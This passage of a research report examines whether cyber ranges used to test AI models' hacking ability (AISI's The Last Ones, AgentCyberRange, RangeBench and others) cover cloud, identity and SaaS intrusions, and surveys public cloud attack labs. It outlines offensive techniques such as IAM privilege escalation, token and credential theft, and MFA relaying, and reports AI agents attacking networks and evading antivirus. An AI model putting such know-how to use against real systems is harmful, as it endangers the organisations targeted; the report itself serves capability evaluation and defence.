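Entry routes understate the part that cloud and SaaS services play. In one campaign that Mandiant describes, callers persuaded employees to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate SaaS application. This appears as voice phishing in the table of entry routes, but the theft depended on the access the employees had granted to the application. The order changes when Mandiant looks only at cloud compromises, meaning intrusions that reached the victim's cloud environment. Voice phishing leads with 23%, followed by third-party compromise with 17% and stolen credentials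 with 16%, while exploits account for 6%.

Mandiant's chapter on cloud compromises doesn't state what share of all cases they make up, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Third-party compromise was the entry route in 5% of all cases and 17% of cloud cases. Even if every third-party case was also a cloud case, cloud cases would be only about 29% of the total (5 divided by 17), or a third allowing for rounding. This assumes that Mandiant classified entry routes the same way in both counts. Cloud intrusions that began with an exploit were therefore at most about 2% of all cases. So in roughly 30% of Mandiant's cases, the intruder exploited software to get in and, as far as Mandiant's classification shows, never reached the victim's cloud environment.

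### Why the figures can't be added or averaged

The reports count different things, even when they use similar words. Mandiant's table counts entry routes, so Tolland's token intruder, who got in through a chat-tool vendor and ended up in AWS, would appear once, as a third-party compromise. Unit 42's table counts affected systems, so the same intruder would appear at least twice, under identity and cloud. Verizon also tracks whether a third party was involved in a breach in any way. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives that share as 30%, six times Mandiant's figure for third parties as an entry route.

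| Figure | Cases behind it | What it counts | Problem as a measure of what host-based ranges miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks: identity, 89% | 750+ Unit 42 cases | Involvement at any stage | Includes stolen passwords used on company-run networks |
| Palo Alto Networks: cloud or SaaS assets, 35% | Same cases | Where investigators had to look | Includes cases decided on company-run machines |
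| Palo Alto Networks: cloud, 20% | Same cases | Involvement at any stage | Lists identity and applications separately, so may omit SaaS thefts |
| Palo Alto Networks: cloud control plane, under 1% | Same cases, two regions | One main type per case | Files hybrid intrusions and mailbox fraud under other types |
| Mandiant: cloud accounts, 9.5% | Mandiant's 2025 cases, probably about 412 | Technique seen at any stage | Misses intrusions that used only a token |
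| Mandiant: third-party compromise, 5% | Mandiant cases with a known entry route | Entry route | Misses intruders who reached the cloud after entering another way |
| Verizon, as reported by Security Point Break: credential abuse, 13% | 22,000+ breaches from many contributors | Entry route | Doesn't separate cloud sign-ins from company-run ones |

An average of the 89% and the 5% would not describe any set of intrusions, and adding the 35% and the 20% would count many cases twice.

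### Who gets into the sample

An incident-response firm sees only the intrusions it is hired to investigate. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that its sample leans towards larger organisations with more mature security, and that it emphasised cases which reveal emerging trends. It also corrected for two vulnerabilities that were overrepresented because it had offered customers help with them. This data leaves out companies that handle an intrusion themselves, such as a small manufacturer that restores its servers from backup after a ransomware attack, or a company that learns of a SaaS theft from its vendor and only changes its keys.

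Supplier thefts make counting harder still. The 700 or more potential victims of the Drift thefts outnumber Mandiant's whole caseload for the year, if the estimate of 412 is right. This one campaign could therefore dominate a count of victims, yet it would add only one intrusion to a count of break-ins at suppliers. Counting break-ins is probably more useful to a test designer who wants to know how many different attack routes exist, but an insurer would want to count victims.

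Statistics from a cloud provider's own platform can show what is common there, but not how common it is among intrusions generally. Microsoft, for example, can observe sign-ins to Entra ID across all its customers, but it sees much less of an intrusion that runs through AWS or a small SaaS vendor.

Most of the companies that publish these figures also sell protection against what they count. Palo Alto Networks' report recommends centralised identity management and secure browsers, and the company sells products in both areas. This doesn't make its counts wrong, but it may help explain why the headline figure is 89% when the same cases also yield 35% and 20%. The same bias can also favour figures on exploited software. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) notes that Tenable, which sells tools for finding and managing vulnerabilities, contributed data on exploitation and patching to the 2026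 DBIR.

Verizon's figures also vary widely between editions. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reports that nearly 38% of breaches in the 2024 edition used compromised credentials, while the 2026 edition puts credential abuse at 13%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and Verizon attributes part of the latest fall to moving pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) into a separate category. The sample of confirmed breaches also nearly doubled from 12,195 in the previous edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Security experts quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) warn against concluding that credential abuse is now a secondary concern, and given these changes the warning seems right.

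Token thefts are probably undercounted. Mandiant saw intruders use application tokens in 5.3% of its cases (about 22) but saw them steal such tokens in only 0.2% (about one), probably because the theft often happens at a supplier, where the victim's investigators have no access. Victims who never notice a token being used won't hire investigators, so their cases don't enter the data at all. Ransomware is much harder to miss because the attacker wants payment. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 10% of its other cases.

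Intrusions through company-run equipment can also stay hidden for a long time, so we can't assume that the missing intrusions are mostly in the cloud. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes intruders installing a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that security software doesn't cover. These intrusions lasted 393 days on average before discovery. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they can't establish how the intruder got in.

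### A range for investigated cases

About 10% to 35% of the cases that reach large incident-response firms probably include at least one step that a host-based range can't represent. The lower figure is based on Mandiant's 9.5% for the use of cloud accounts, which is probably low because it excludes intrusions that relied only on tokens. The upper figure is the 35% that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reports for cloud or SaaS assets, close to the maximum of a third implied by Mandiant's data on entry routes. The 35% may be too high because it includes cases in which the cloud part was incidental. It could also be too low if investigators counted some sign-ins through Okta or Entra ID only as identity matters. Palo Alto Networks doesn't publish separate figures for those services and Active Directory.

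The share of intrusions that happen entirely outside company-run machines must be smaller than the share with at least one step outside them, but none of these reports measures it. There is no defensible range for intrusions in general, because nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed or uninvestigated. The share also depends on whether the Drift thefts count as one intrusion or as 700.

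## What do the ranges used to test AI models contain?

The builders of the ranges used to test AI models vary widely in how much they publish about what the ranges contain. The builders of one range say it doesn't test the abuse of cloud permissions. Others describe machines and software flaws without mentioning cloud services, and some keep their scenarios private.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

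The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has reported results on two ranges. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

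AISI's posts about its results don't list the machines or software in either range, but refer readers to a separate paper. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute started building ranges. It had been using capture-the-flag exercises, which mostly ran on Linux and had at most a handful of containers (isolated packages of software that share a computer). The containers could usually all reach each other, so an agent could map the whole network with a quick scan. AISI wanted several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues in one place that helped with an attack elsewhere, so it moved to virtual machines on dedicated servers.

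The ranges also assume that the attacker already has access to the network. Ghanem explained that there are many ways to get in, and that AISI was more interested in what a model could do next. The assumption makes sense for an intrusion like the one through the clerk's PC at Tolland, but it would leave out getting a working password, the most important part of the Snowflake thefts.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

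The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, and was the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its improvement on cyber benchmarks as modest.

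These results also depend on AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) include The Last Ones in their study of such limits, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and find that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. During the runs, the agents learned whether they had completed the whole task but received no signal for partial progress.

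According to AISI, Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access and told it to attack. But the ranges have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that real companies often have. Models also aren't penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI therefore can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

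All these caveats concern how well the network is defended. AISI plans to add active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. It also mentions new ranges but doesn't describe them. Better defences would make The Last Ones harder, but they wouldn't test whether a model can use a stolen OAuth token or find a dangerous permission in an AWS policy.

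### Wikis and build servers in AgentCyberRange

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes its publicly released test environment in much more detail. One part contains 110 flaws in 15 web applications. The other tests what an attacker does inside a network, and consists of eight ranges with 156 hosts in total, each of them a container. A typical range has about 20 hosts across three to seven subnets, but the intended attack passes through only three to six hosts. The others are decoys or supporting services, on which an agent can waste a lot of time.

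Liu and colleagues sort the techniques in these eight ranges into 12 categories. Lateral movement, service pivoting and file-share pivoting take the agent from one machine to another. Privilege escalation gives it root, the account with full control of a machine. Internal reconnaissance, file and configuration discovery, and credential discovery are ways to search for useful information. Credential reuse means trying a password or key somewhere else. Two more categories involve databases and the systems that store and build source code. The last two are persistence and defence evasion.

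Many of these names would also fit the token intrusion at Tolland, where the intruder reused an AWS key and created a second one to keep access. But the range tests these skills on machines. To test persistence, it restarts some hosts periodically, so the agent has to set up a way back in, such as a reusable tunnel. Restarting a machine would have no effect on the second AWS key at Tolland, so a good persistence score here doesn't show that an agent can keep its access to a cloud account.

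The builders wanted to include modern company infrastructure, such as wikis, AI applications and CI/CD systems, which automatically build, test and release software. One range has the Confluence wiki, the GitLab code-hosting system and the Jenkins build server. They run in containers on the internal network, and the agent can attack the server underneath. It gets into Confluence by exploiting a known software flaw. Companies can also rent products like Confluence and GitLab as online services. To get data from a company that rents its wiki, an intruder would more likely need an employee's account or a token.

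After the agent gets into the wiki, the intended path is closer to a SaaS theft. The agent finds GitLab credentials through the wiki, signs in to GitLab, reads another application's source code, and exploits a flaw in it. The Drift intruders similarly searched exported Salesforce records for AWS keys. In the example Liu and colleagues analyse, none of the agents completed the path. They took over the Confluence server but didn't search the wiki systematically, so they never reached GitLab. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, also failed.

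This doesn't show that agents are generally bad at finding and using credentials. In another range, GPT-5.5 found a website administrator's credentials in a database and used them to sign in to a machine in the next part of the network. The instructions may also have discouraged agents from reading the wiki, because they said that the score depended mainly on how many hosts the agent reached and that the agent should keep moving.

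Twelve of the 110 flaws in the web part of AgentCyberRange let an attacker make the web server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, which is called server-side request forgery. On a rented cloud server such as the one that runs Tolland's web shop, a flaw like this can sometimes give the attacker another route into the cloud by exposing the temporary credentials of the server's role. In the test, the agent only has to prove the flaw by making the server contact a listening program, and it doesn't have to obtain or use any cloud credentials.

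Liu and colleagues list the main gaps in their evaluation: cloud IAM abuse, Windows domain attacks, phishing, supply-chain compromise and social engineering. The evaluation therefore leaves out much of what happened in the Drift and Vercel intrusions, which began at suppliers, and both halves of the Storm-0501 intrusion.

Unlike AISI's ranges, AgentCyberRange has some defenders. Some of its ranges run antivirus software, and in selected ranges an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed sign-ins. The attacking agents could get around the antivirus software by rewriting files it had deleted, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services set up to reveal intruders. An intruder who uses a valid SaaS token leaves none of these signs on a company's machines, so an agent that is noisy in these ranges might still go unnoticed in a SaaS application.

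### What the scores measure

An agent that takes over a host in AgentCyberRange must write a marker file to a specified folder on that host. If the task includes gaining root, only root can write to that folder. A program then checks for the file and counts the host as compromised if it is there. The result is hard to fake and needs no human judgement, but the check can only record intrusions that reach a host.

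Suppose the builders added Tolland's SaaS customer database to one of the ranges. An agent that found a valid token in the wiki and exported every customer record would get no points, because it wouldn't have taken over a machine where it could write the marker file. An agent that took over a server with nothing valuable on it would get a point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount partial progress and other valid routes. To include SaaS theft properly, the builders would need to change the scoring as well as add the application.

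GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, scored highest in these eight ranges, averaging 31.7% over three attempts. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 41 targets (13 of 41 is 31.7%). That total is close to the 43 hosts on the intended attack paths, so the score doesn't mean that the agent took over nearly a third of all 156 hosts. The score rises to 43.9% if success in any of the three attempts counts. When the agent receives a map of the network and details of the weaknesses, it averages 46.3%.

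Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, and the other four systems averaged between 5.7% and 13.0%. Claude's average excludes 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue for safety reasons. Each agent had at most 500 steps and two hours per task, and Liu and colleagues note that higher limits might increase success rates.

Other scoring methods could cover cloud intrusions more easily. The Last Ones counts steps, and a designer can define a step as anything the test system can observe, including the use of a stolen token. Ghanem also wanted ranges to measure whether an attack has its intended effect, such as getting data out of the network. A test that checked whether the customer list had reached an outside server would work equally well whether the agent took the list from Tolland's own servers or from its SaaS customer database.

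### Over a thousand ranges from known software flaws

AgentCyberRange took six security experts to build. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work with AI agents. It starts with 257 programs that researchers had already packaged, each with a publicly known flaw. One agent attacks each program in isolation, and another finds out what a successful attack makes possible. The system then looks for attacks it can chain together, where each gives the intruder what the next one needs. It places the programs in a network, and an agent carries out the whole chain to confirm that it works.

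RangeBench has 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. Each chain runs through three parts of a network, with one vulnerable machine in each, and appears in four versions with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The agent has a hidden objective to reach on each vulnerable machine.

RangeBench is by far the largest collection here, but Jiang and colleagues describe its contents as linear chains of known flaws in containerised networks. This is because a program qualifies only if it has a known flaw and the system can install and run it as a network service. SaaS vendors usually run their products themselves and don't give customers a copy to install. Neither Tolland's token intruder nor the Drift intruders used a flaw in the AWS or Salesforce software, so adding more known flaws would produce more ranges without adding this kind of intrusion.

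The rules for joining attacks together have the same limitation. The system recognises six abilities an attack can give the intruder: running commands, reading files, writing files, reaching another part of the network, finding credentials and signing in. Finding a key and signing in with it could represent the start of a cloud intrusion, but none of the abilities covers changing permissions, which is how Tolland's intruder became an AWS administrator and how Storm-0501 gave itself the Owner role in Azure.

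Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best of the four models tested. It completed 55.7% of the ranges when told which services to attack, which flaws they had and any credentials it needed, but 15.4% when given only the entry address and the objective. The number of machines had a smaller effect on its success rate, which with full information fell from 60.8% in the smallest networks to 50.2% in the largest, though the largest took many more tool calls. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to a range's difficulty, as well as to its coverage.

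Kimi-K3's 15.4% in Jiang and colleagues' tests and GPT-5.5's 31.7% on AgentCyberRange don't show which model or range is better, because the models, tasks and scoring all differed. Jiang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt of at most 300 turns and one hour, and counted only complete attacks, while AgentCyberRange gives credit for each target host.

### Company-run identity and private scenarios

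Game of Active Directory, a widely used practice lab maintained by the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, covers identity attacks, but only against systems that companies run themselves. It consists of five Windows Server machines in three Active Directory domains, with deliberate weaknesses such as reused passwords, excessive permissions and badly configured trust between groups of domains. The attacker starts with an ordinary employee's password and tries to gain control of all three domains.

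An agent that does well here has to follow chains of permissions from one account to another, as it would in the cloud. But it works with Kerberos tickets, Windows password hashes and domain controllers, and knowing these doesn't teach it how OAuth grants or AWS roles work. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) mentions no connection between its lab and Entra ID, and no synchronisation server like the ones Storm-0501 used to cross into the cloud.

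In that paper, nine models directed by a program called NeuroSploit covered between 96% and 100% of the attack techniques in the lab. Claude Opus 4.8 took control of all three domains in 134 minutes. Three Claude models working without NeuroSploit covered only 21% to 54% of the techniques. However, dos Santos was testing his own tool, which came with 22 sets of instructions for attacking Active Directory and seven prepared attack sequences. The lab is also public, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. The results show that these models can carry out well-known Active Directory attacks with detailed guidance, but not that they could break into an unfamiliar company.

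Private ranges avoid leaked solutions, but outsiders can't check what they contain. *CyScenarioBench* describes how Irregular, a company that tests AI models, designs a private set of scenarios from real incidents. The networks consist of containers with realistic operating systems and applications, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, login portals and internal wikis. An agent may also have to understand trust between Active Directory domains.

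Some of Irregular's scenarios include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and others hide passwords in recordings of meetings. This covers part of what AgentCyberRange leaves out. Deceiving employees is relevant to the cloud because voice phishing was the most common way attackers got in, among the cloud compromises that Mandiant investigated. But a caller can use the same deception to get a Windows password or an OAuth grant, and Irregular doesn't say which systems the employees' credentials open. It also doesn't mention cloud control planes or SaaS applications, though some scenarios could well include them, since they come from real incidents.

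The security firm SpecterOps sells ready-made and custom ranges for testing AI. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges AISI used in its research on multi-step attacks. The firm offers dozens of scenarios based on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. It mentions attacks on cloud infrastructure only for the capture-the-flag ranges it uses to train security staff. However, it doesn't list what the AI ranges contain, so they may include cloud systems too.

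### What is known about coverage

In the table, "none described" means that the builders or testers describe the range's components but don't mention this one. "Not in posts" means that AISI's two posts on its results don't make clear whether the range includes the component, though its separate paper on the ranges may. "Not disclosed" means that the scenario's contents are private.

| Range | Hosts | Active Directory | Cloud control plane | Cloud identity provider | SaaS | Defenders |
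|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | None |
| Cooling Tower | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | Not in posts | None |
| AgentCyberRange | 156 in eight ranges | Attacks on it excluded | Abuse of cloud permissions excluded | None described | None described | In some ranges |
| RangeBench | About 7 to 50 visible per range | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described |
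| Game of Active Directory | 5 | Yes | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| CyScenarioBench | Not disclosed | Mentioned | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Monitoring tools that respond |

The table doesn't cover the cyber ranges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. It also leaves out the networks used to test Incalmo, a system that helps language models attack several connected machines. The table therefore doesn't show whether any of these ranges or networks include cloud or token scenarios.

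The evidence of a gap is strongest for the three environments whose components are public. AgentCyberRange explicitly excludes cloud permissions. RangeBench and Game of Active Directory almost certainly lack cloud targets, because their descriptions explain how the networks are built and what an attacker can do in them without mentioning any. Whether CyScenarioBench includes cloud or SaaS targets is unknown, and AISI's posts are too brief to support a conclusion about its two ranges. A good score on any of the three public environments is therefore very little evidence of how a model would perform in a cloud intrusion, but these sources don't show that nobody tests AI models on such intrusions.

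### Running a range in the cloud

A range can run on rented cloud computers without testing cloud intrusions. Researchers could rent five virtual machines from AWS and install Game of Active Directory on them. The agent would still face the same Windows servers and three domains. An AWS control plane would manage those machines, but the agent would have no credentials for it and would gain nothing in the test by attacking it.

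A range on a single office server could test some cloud skills if it realistically imitated a control plane, with identities, roles and policies that an agent could misuse. To find out what a range tests, we therefore have to look at which credentials the agent can obtain, what it can do with them, and what earns points.

Most host-based ranges are meant to keep the layer that manages the machines out of the agent's reach. AgentCyberRange runs on Docker, software that creates and controls containers, and its instructions say that marker files placed through Docker don't count. The rule is sensible because an agent that controlled Docker could put a file on every host without breaking into any of them. But a cloud control plane has similar power over rented machines and storage, and real intruders such as Storm-0501 attack it. An agent that took control of it in a cloud range would deserve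 a high score.

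## Which cloud, identity and SaaS attack labs already exist?

Security firms and individual researchers have built many practice labs with real control planes, mostly to train people or to check that alarms work. In several labs, an intruder can succeed by misusing a role or a policy, whereas an agent in AgentCyberRange's eight networks scores only by taking over hosts. But few of the labs involve SaaS products, and most have solutions on the internet.

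### Deliberately weak cloud accounts

Most public labs run in the learner's own cloud account. The learner downloads a description of the resources, and the program Terraform builds them through the provider's control plane. These are real users, roles, policies and storage areas with deliberate mistakes in them, so each request succeeds or fails under the provider's own rules. The learner also pays the provider's prices, which can be very low. INE's *GCPGoat*, a lab on Google's cloud, costs $0.03 an hour after the free allowance runs out.

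Rhino Security Labs' *CloudGoat* lists 25 scenarios, each with its own starting point and goal. The tool can also deploy to Azure, but all 25 are on AWS.

One of the easier scenarios uses old versions of a policy. When an administrator edits a policy, AWS keeps the earlier versions, and only one version is in force at a time. The learner starts with the keys of a user who can do very little beyond reading the old versions and choosing which one applies. One of them gives full administrator rights, and the learner has to notice it and restore it. The permission to switch versions looks harmless because it only brings back something an administrator once wrote, whereas Tolland's build script had a much more obviously dangerous permission, to attach any policy to any identity. The learner doesn't need a software flaw or a second password, and a tester can confirm success by checking which version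 is in force.

Other CloudGoat scenarios mix cloud and machine skills. In one, an outsider uses a misconfigured web server to obtain its role's temporary credentials, then copies private data from cloud storage. The comparable attack in AgentCyberRange ends when the server contacts a listening program. In most CloudGoat scenarios the learner has to find a hidden secret, though in one the goal is to delete a particular server. Two recent scenarios involve AI agents hosted on AWS. In one, the learner can change the functions that an agent calls and has to use that access to reach a secret.

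Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* covers only permissions. It adds over 250 IAM resources to an AWS account, with 31 ways to gain higher privileges. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) has more than 100 labs on AWS. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built the first 65 or so to verify the entries in its catalogue of privilege-escalation techniques. It then added longer routes. Some cross from a development account into a production account and need two or three AWS accounts. These cross-account routes resemble the step in which Tolland's intruder assumed a role in the backup account.

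The equivalents on other clouds rely more on website flaws. GCPGoat and INE's *AzureGoat* each place badly configured storage and identities behind a blog application with common web vulnerabilities. An agent that can't exploit the blog's flaws may never reach the cloud part, so a low score could reflect poor web skills.

Smaller collections include *CloudFoxable*, which has 18 challenges on AWS, and Tenable's *CNAPPgoat*, which deploys individual misconfigurations on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Tenable aims to cover as many kinds of mistake as possible, so most of CNAPPgoat's scenarios don't form a multi-stage attack.

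### Hosted challenges

Some labs run in the organiser's cloud account, and the player needs only a browser or a command line. The security researcher Scott Piper made flaws.cloud, which sudoninja's *Vulnerable Cloud Labs* describes as a step-by-step route through mistakes such as leaking storage and exposed server credentials. The security firm Wiz runs the Big IAM Challenge, in which players read a policy and try to find its weakness. Pwned Labs offers a larger collection of separate exercises. In all of these labs, players typically prove success by finding a flag or reaching the next level.

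BrokenAzure.Cloud, from the security firm Secura, is a similar challenge on Azure. Secura wanted it to be available at all hours without anyone setting it up on request. Secura says one difficulty was building a contained application in which only the expected attack chain would work. A public host has good reason to want this, since a player who found another route might damage the lab for everyone else or run up a large bill. But in a test of an AI agent, the same restriction would block a valid route the designer hadn't expected, and the test would record a failure.

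Hosted challenges are also awkward for testers because the organiser owns the account. Without the control-plane logs, a tester can see what the agent sent and received, but not what else it changed. Testers also can't add a decoy or a new identity to see how the agent copes.

### Replaying one technique at a time

Stratus Red Team, a free tool from Datadog, carries out individual attack techniques in a live cloud account so that defenders can see whether their alerts work. In *Introducing Stratus Red Team, an Adversary Emulation Tool for the Cloud*, christophetd writes that one difficulty in cloud security was reproducing attackers' methods in live environments.

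The tool covers AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Entra ID and Amazon's Kubernetes service. Datadog Security Labs gives examples such as stealing a server's credentials, stopping a CloudTrail log and copying data out of storage. The list of techniques on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, also includes ways to keep access to Entra ID, such as adding a guest user or putting a back door in an existing application.

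Each Stratus Red Team technique is self-contained. The user chooses it, the tool executes it, and the test succeeds if the expected alert appears. An agent that ran Stratus Red Team would show only that it could operate the tool, because it wouldn't have to find a weakness or decide what to do next. The tool would be more useful to people building a cloud range, who could use it to check that their logging works before they test an agent.

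They would have to choose their alerts carefully. Stratus Red Team puts its own name in the requests it sends, and the rule in Datadog's *Stratus Red Team usage* searches cloud logs for that name. An agent that used the same technique without the tool wouldn't trigger the rule.

### Identity labs

*EntraGoat*, from the identity security firm Semperis, creates weaknesses in the learner's own Entra ID tenant. Each of its six challenges has a setup script, a removal script and a hidden flag. Elkabas and Nahum of Semperis describe exercises in which learners turn an ordinary user into a Global Administrator, misuse badly configured applications, and activate a privileged role to reset an administrator's second factor. The challenges stay within one cloud tenant, whereas Storm-0501 had to move back and forth between company-run servers and the cloud to become a Global Administrator.

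BadZure also creates a weak Entra ID tenant, filled with invented users, groups and applications, and can assign them dangerous permissions at random. The randomness makes it more promising for AI tests than a fixed puzzle, since a model that has read about one BadZure tenant would still need to explore the next.

Microsoft's SimuLand covers hybrid sign-in. In its best-known exercise, the intruder starts on a company network, steals the certificate that a sign-in server uses to sign statements about users, and forges a statement to reach cloud email. This closely resembles the forged tokens and statements in the Storm-0558 and Storm-0501 cases. But SimuLand comes with a guide that explains each step and the traces it leaves in Microsoft's security products. A tester would have to remove the guide and decide what counts as success.

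PurpleCloud offers a broader hybrid environment. According to n7wera's *Azure Vulnerable labs and learning platforms*, it can deploy both Active Directory and Entra ID, along with a system that collects and analyses security logs. Researchers have to supply their own attack goal because PurpleCloud only provides an environment to experiment in.

### Kubernetes and build pipelines

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, and it has its own control plane, identities and permissions. Kubernetes Goat is a deliberately insecure cluster that learners can run on their own computer or in a cloud, with guided exercises. Jebaraj's *GCP Goat*, which is separate from INE's similarly named project, has scenarios on Google's Kubernetes, database and storage services.

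CI/CD Goat focuses on the systems that build and release software. It runs Jenkins, GitLab and related programs in containers on one computer, and players look for flags by exploiting how these programs handle code and secrets. This tests skills that mattered in the Salesloft and Vercel intrusions, where the attackers sought credentials in developers' systems, but the lab doesn't use an account with a cloud provider.

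christophetd's *Implementing a Vulnerable AWS DevOps Environment as a CloudGoat Scenario* describes an invented company whose customers send sensitive data to its service every minute. A pipeline automatically deploys new code to production within a few minutes. The learner starts with AWS credentials, and anyone who can change the code in the pipeline can change what the live service does with the data. The steady traffic from simulated customers is unusual, since most of these labs have no activity until the learner acts.

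### Which labs are still active

Cloud labs can stop working when a provider changes a service or a default setting, so they need maintenance more than a stored copy of an old Windows server does. The dates in the table come from the projects' own announcements, Rhino Security Labs' list of repositories, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software that has entries for Stratus Red Team, GCPGoat and AzureGoat. "Unclear" means there is no reliable evidence on whether anyone worked on the lab in 2026.

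| Lab | Where it runs | How a tester recognises success | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudGoat | Learner's AWS account | A secret, higher privileges or a specified change | April 2026 |
| Pathfinding Labs | Learner's AWS accounts | Access to the role or data at the end of a known path | May 2026 |
| Stratus Red Team | Any supported live account | An alert appears | February 2026 |
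| EntraGoat | Learner's Entra ID tenant | A flag | Shown at Black Hat Asia 2026 |
| GCPGoat | Learner's Google Cloud account | Completion of an escalation path | October 2024, as of April 2025 |
| AzureGoat | Learner's Azure account | Completion of an escalation path | February 2024, as of June 2024 |
| IAM Vulnerable | Learner's AWS account | Higher privileges | Unclear |
| BadZure | Learner's Entra ID tenant | Higher privileges | Unclear |
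| SimuLand | Company-run servers and a Microsoft tenant | Completion of a guided exercise | Unclear |
| Kubernetes Goat | Learner's own cluster | Completion of a guided exercise | Unclear |
| CI/CD Goat | Containers on one computer | A flag | Unclear |

### Little on tokens stolen from suppliers

The labs above are mostly about two of the five platforms in an older version of MITRE's cloud matrix of attack techniques. Those two are infrastructure as a service and Entra ID (listed under its former name, Azure AD). The other three are Office 365, Google Workspace and other SaaS.

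None of these labs' descriptions mentions a supplier that holds tokens for many customers' SaaS tenants, the arrangement that made the Drift thefts possible. To represent it, a lab would need at least the supplier's systems, a SaaS product that accepts the supplier's tokens, and two or more customer tenants. It would also need an employee's earlier consent, with realistic scopes, to determine what each token can reach. Pathfinding Labs has the closest structure because some of its routes cross between AWS accounts. But one learner owns all those accounts, and the intruder crosses between them by assuming a role rather than using a token that a customer gave to another company.

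Existing labs do a better job of covering the theft of a token from a user. 0x13hrafnulf's list of cloud-lab walkthroughs includes an exercise on getting past Azure's second factor with Evilginx, which relays a victim's sign-in through a fake page and keeps the resulting session. In a CloudGoat scenario, the learner tampers with a website's code and captures a simulated administrator's credentials. Doing both well wouldn't show that an agent knew how to use 700 customers' refresh tokens.

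The lack of a supplier-theft lab looks like the largest gap among public labs. Someone may have built one privately, and Irregular and SpecterOps don't disclose enough about their scenarios to rule that out.

### Could simulated offices fill the gap?

AI researchers have built simulated workplaces to test agents on office work rather than attacks. Three of them contain the kinds of applications an intruder would find in a real company.

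TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues released in 2024, simulates a small software company. It runs GitLab, a file-sharing service, a project tracker and a chat system, and language models play the agent's colleagues. A tester could hide a key in a chat message or shared document and see whether an agent finds it and uses it elsewhere. This would reproduce how the Drift intruders searched support cases for credentials. GitLab also has real permissions and can issue OAuth grants. But the benchmark's tasks are ordinary office work, and none requires the agent to abuse a grant or rewards it for avoiding notice. The programs also run on the tester's own machines, so the benchmark lacks a service shared by separate customers.

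AppWorld, published by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues in the same year, has nine everyday applications, such as email, shopping and payments, and about 100 invented users. An agent acts for one of these users. It signs in to an application with that person's password and receives an access token for its requests. No application has standing permission to access another's data, and nobody sees a consent page. The scoring would also need to change. AppWorld checks the applications' databases after a task, including for changes the agent shouldn't have made, but an intruder who only copied every contact would leave the databases unchanged. To detect that, a tester would need a record of what the agent read.

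CRMArena is the closest to a real target. Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues filled a real Salesforce environment with invented customer records and gave agents customer-service tasks, such as finding the right employee for a case. An agent that does these tasks learns to use the same kinds of records and queries as the Drift intruders. Salesforce also supplies real permissions, connected applications and, in some editions, detailed event logs. But the benchmark gives the agent legitimate access, so turning it into an attack lab would require adding an outside supplier, a stolen token, a second tenant and a score for data theft. That would probably take less work than building an imitation of Salesforce from scratch.

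### The solutions are public

Training labs need to provide solutions, since a learner who gets stuck would otherwise give up. CloudGoat links to a cheat sheet at the end of each scenario's walkthrough, and EntraGoat includes a solution for every challenge. GCPGoat and AzureGoat include attack manuals. Datadog Security Labs publishes every command needed to exploit the weakness in each of its labs, and a script that runs the whole attack.

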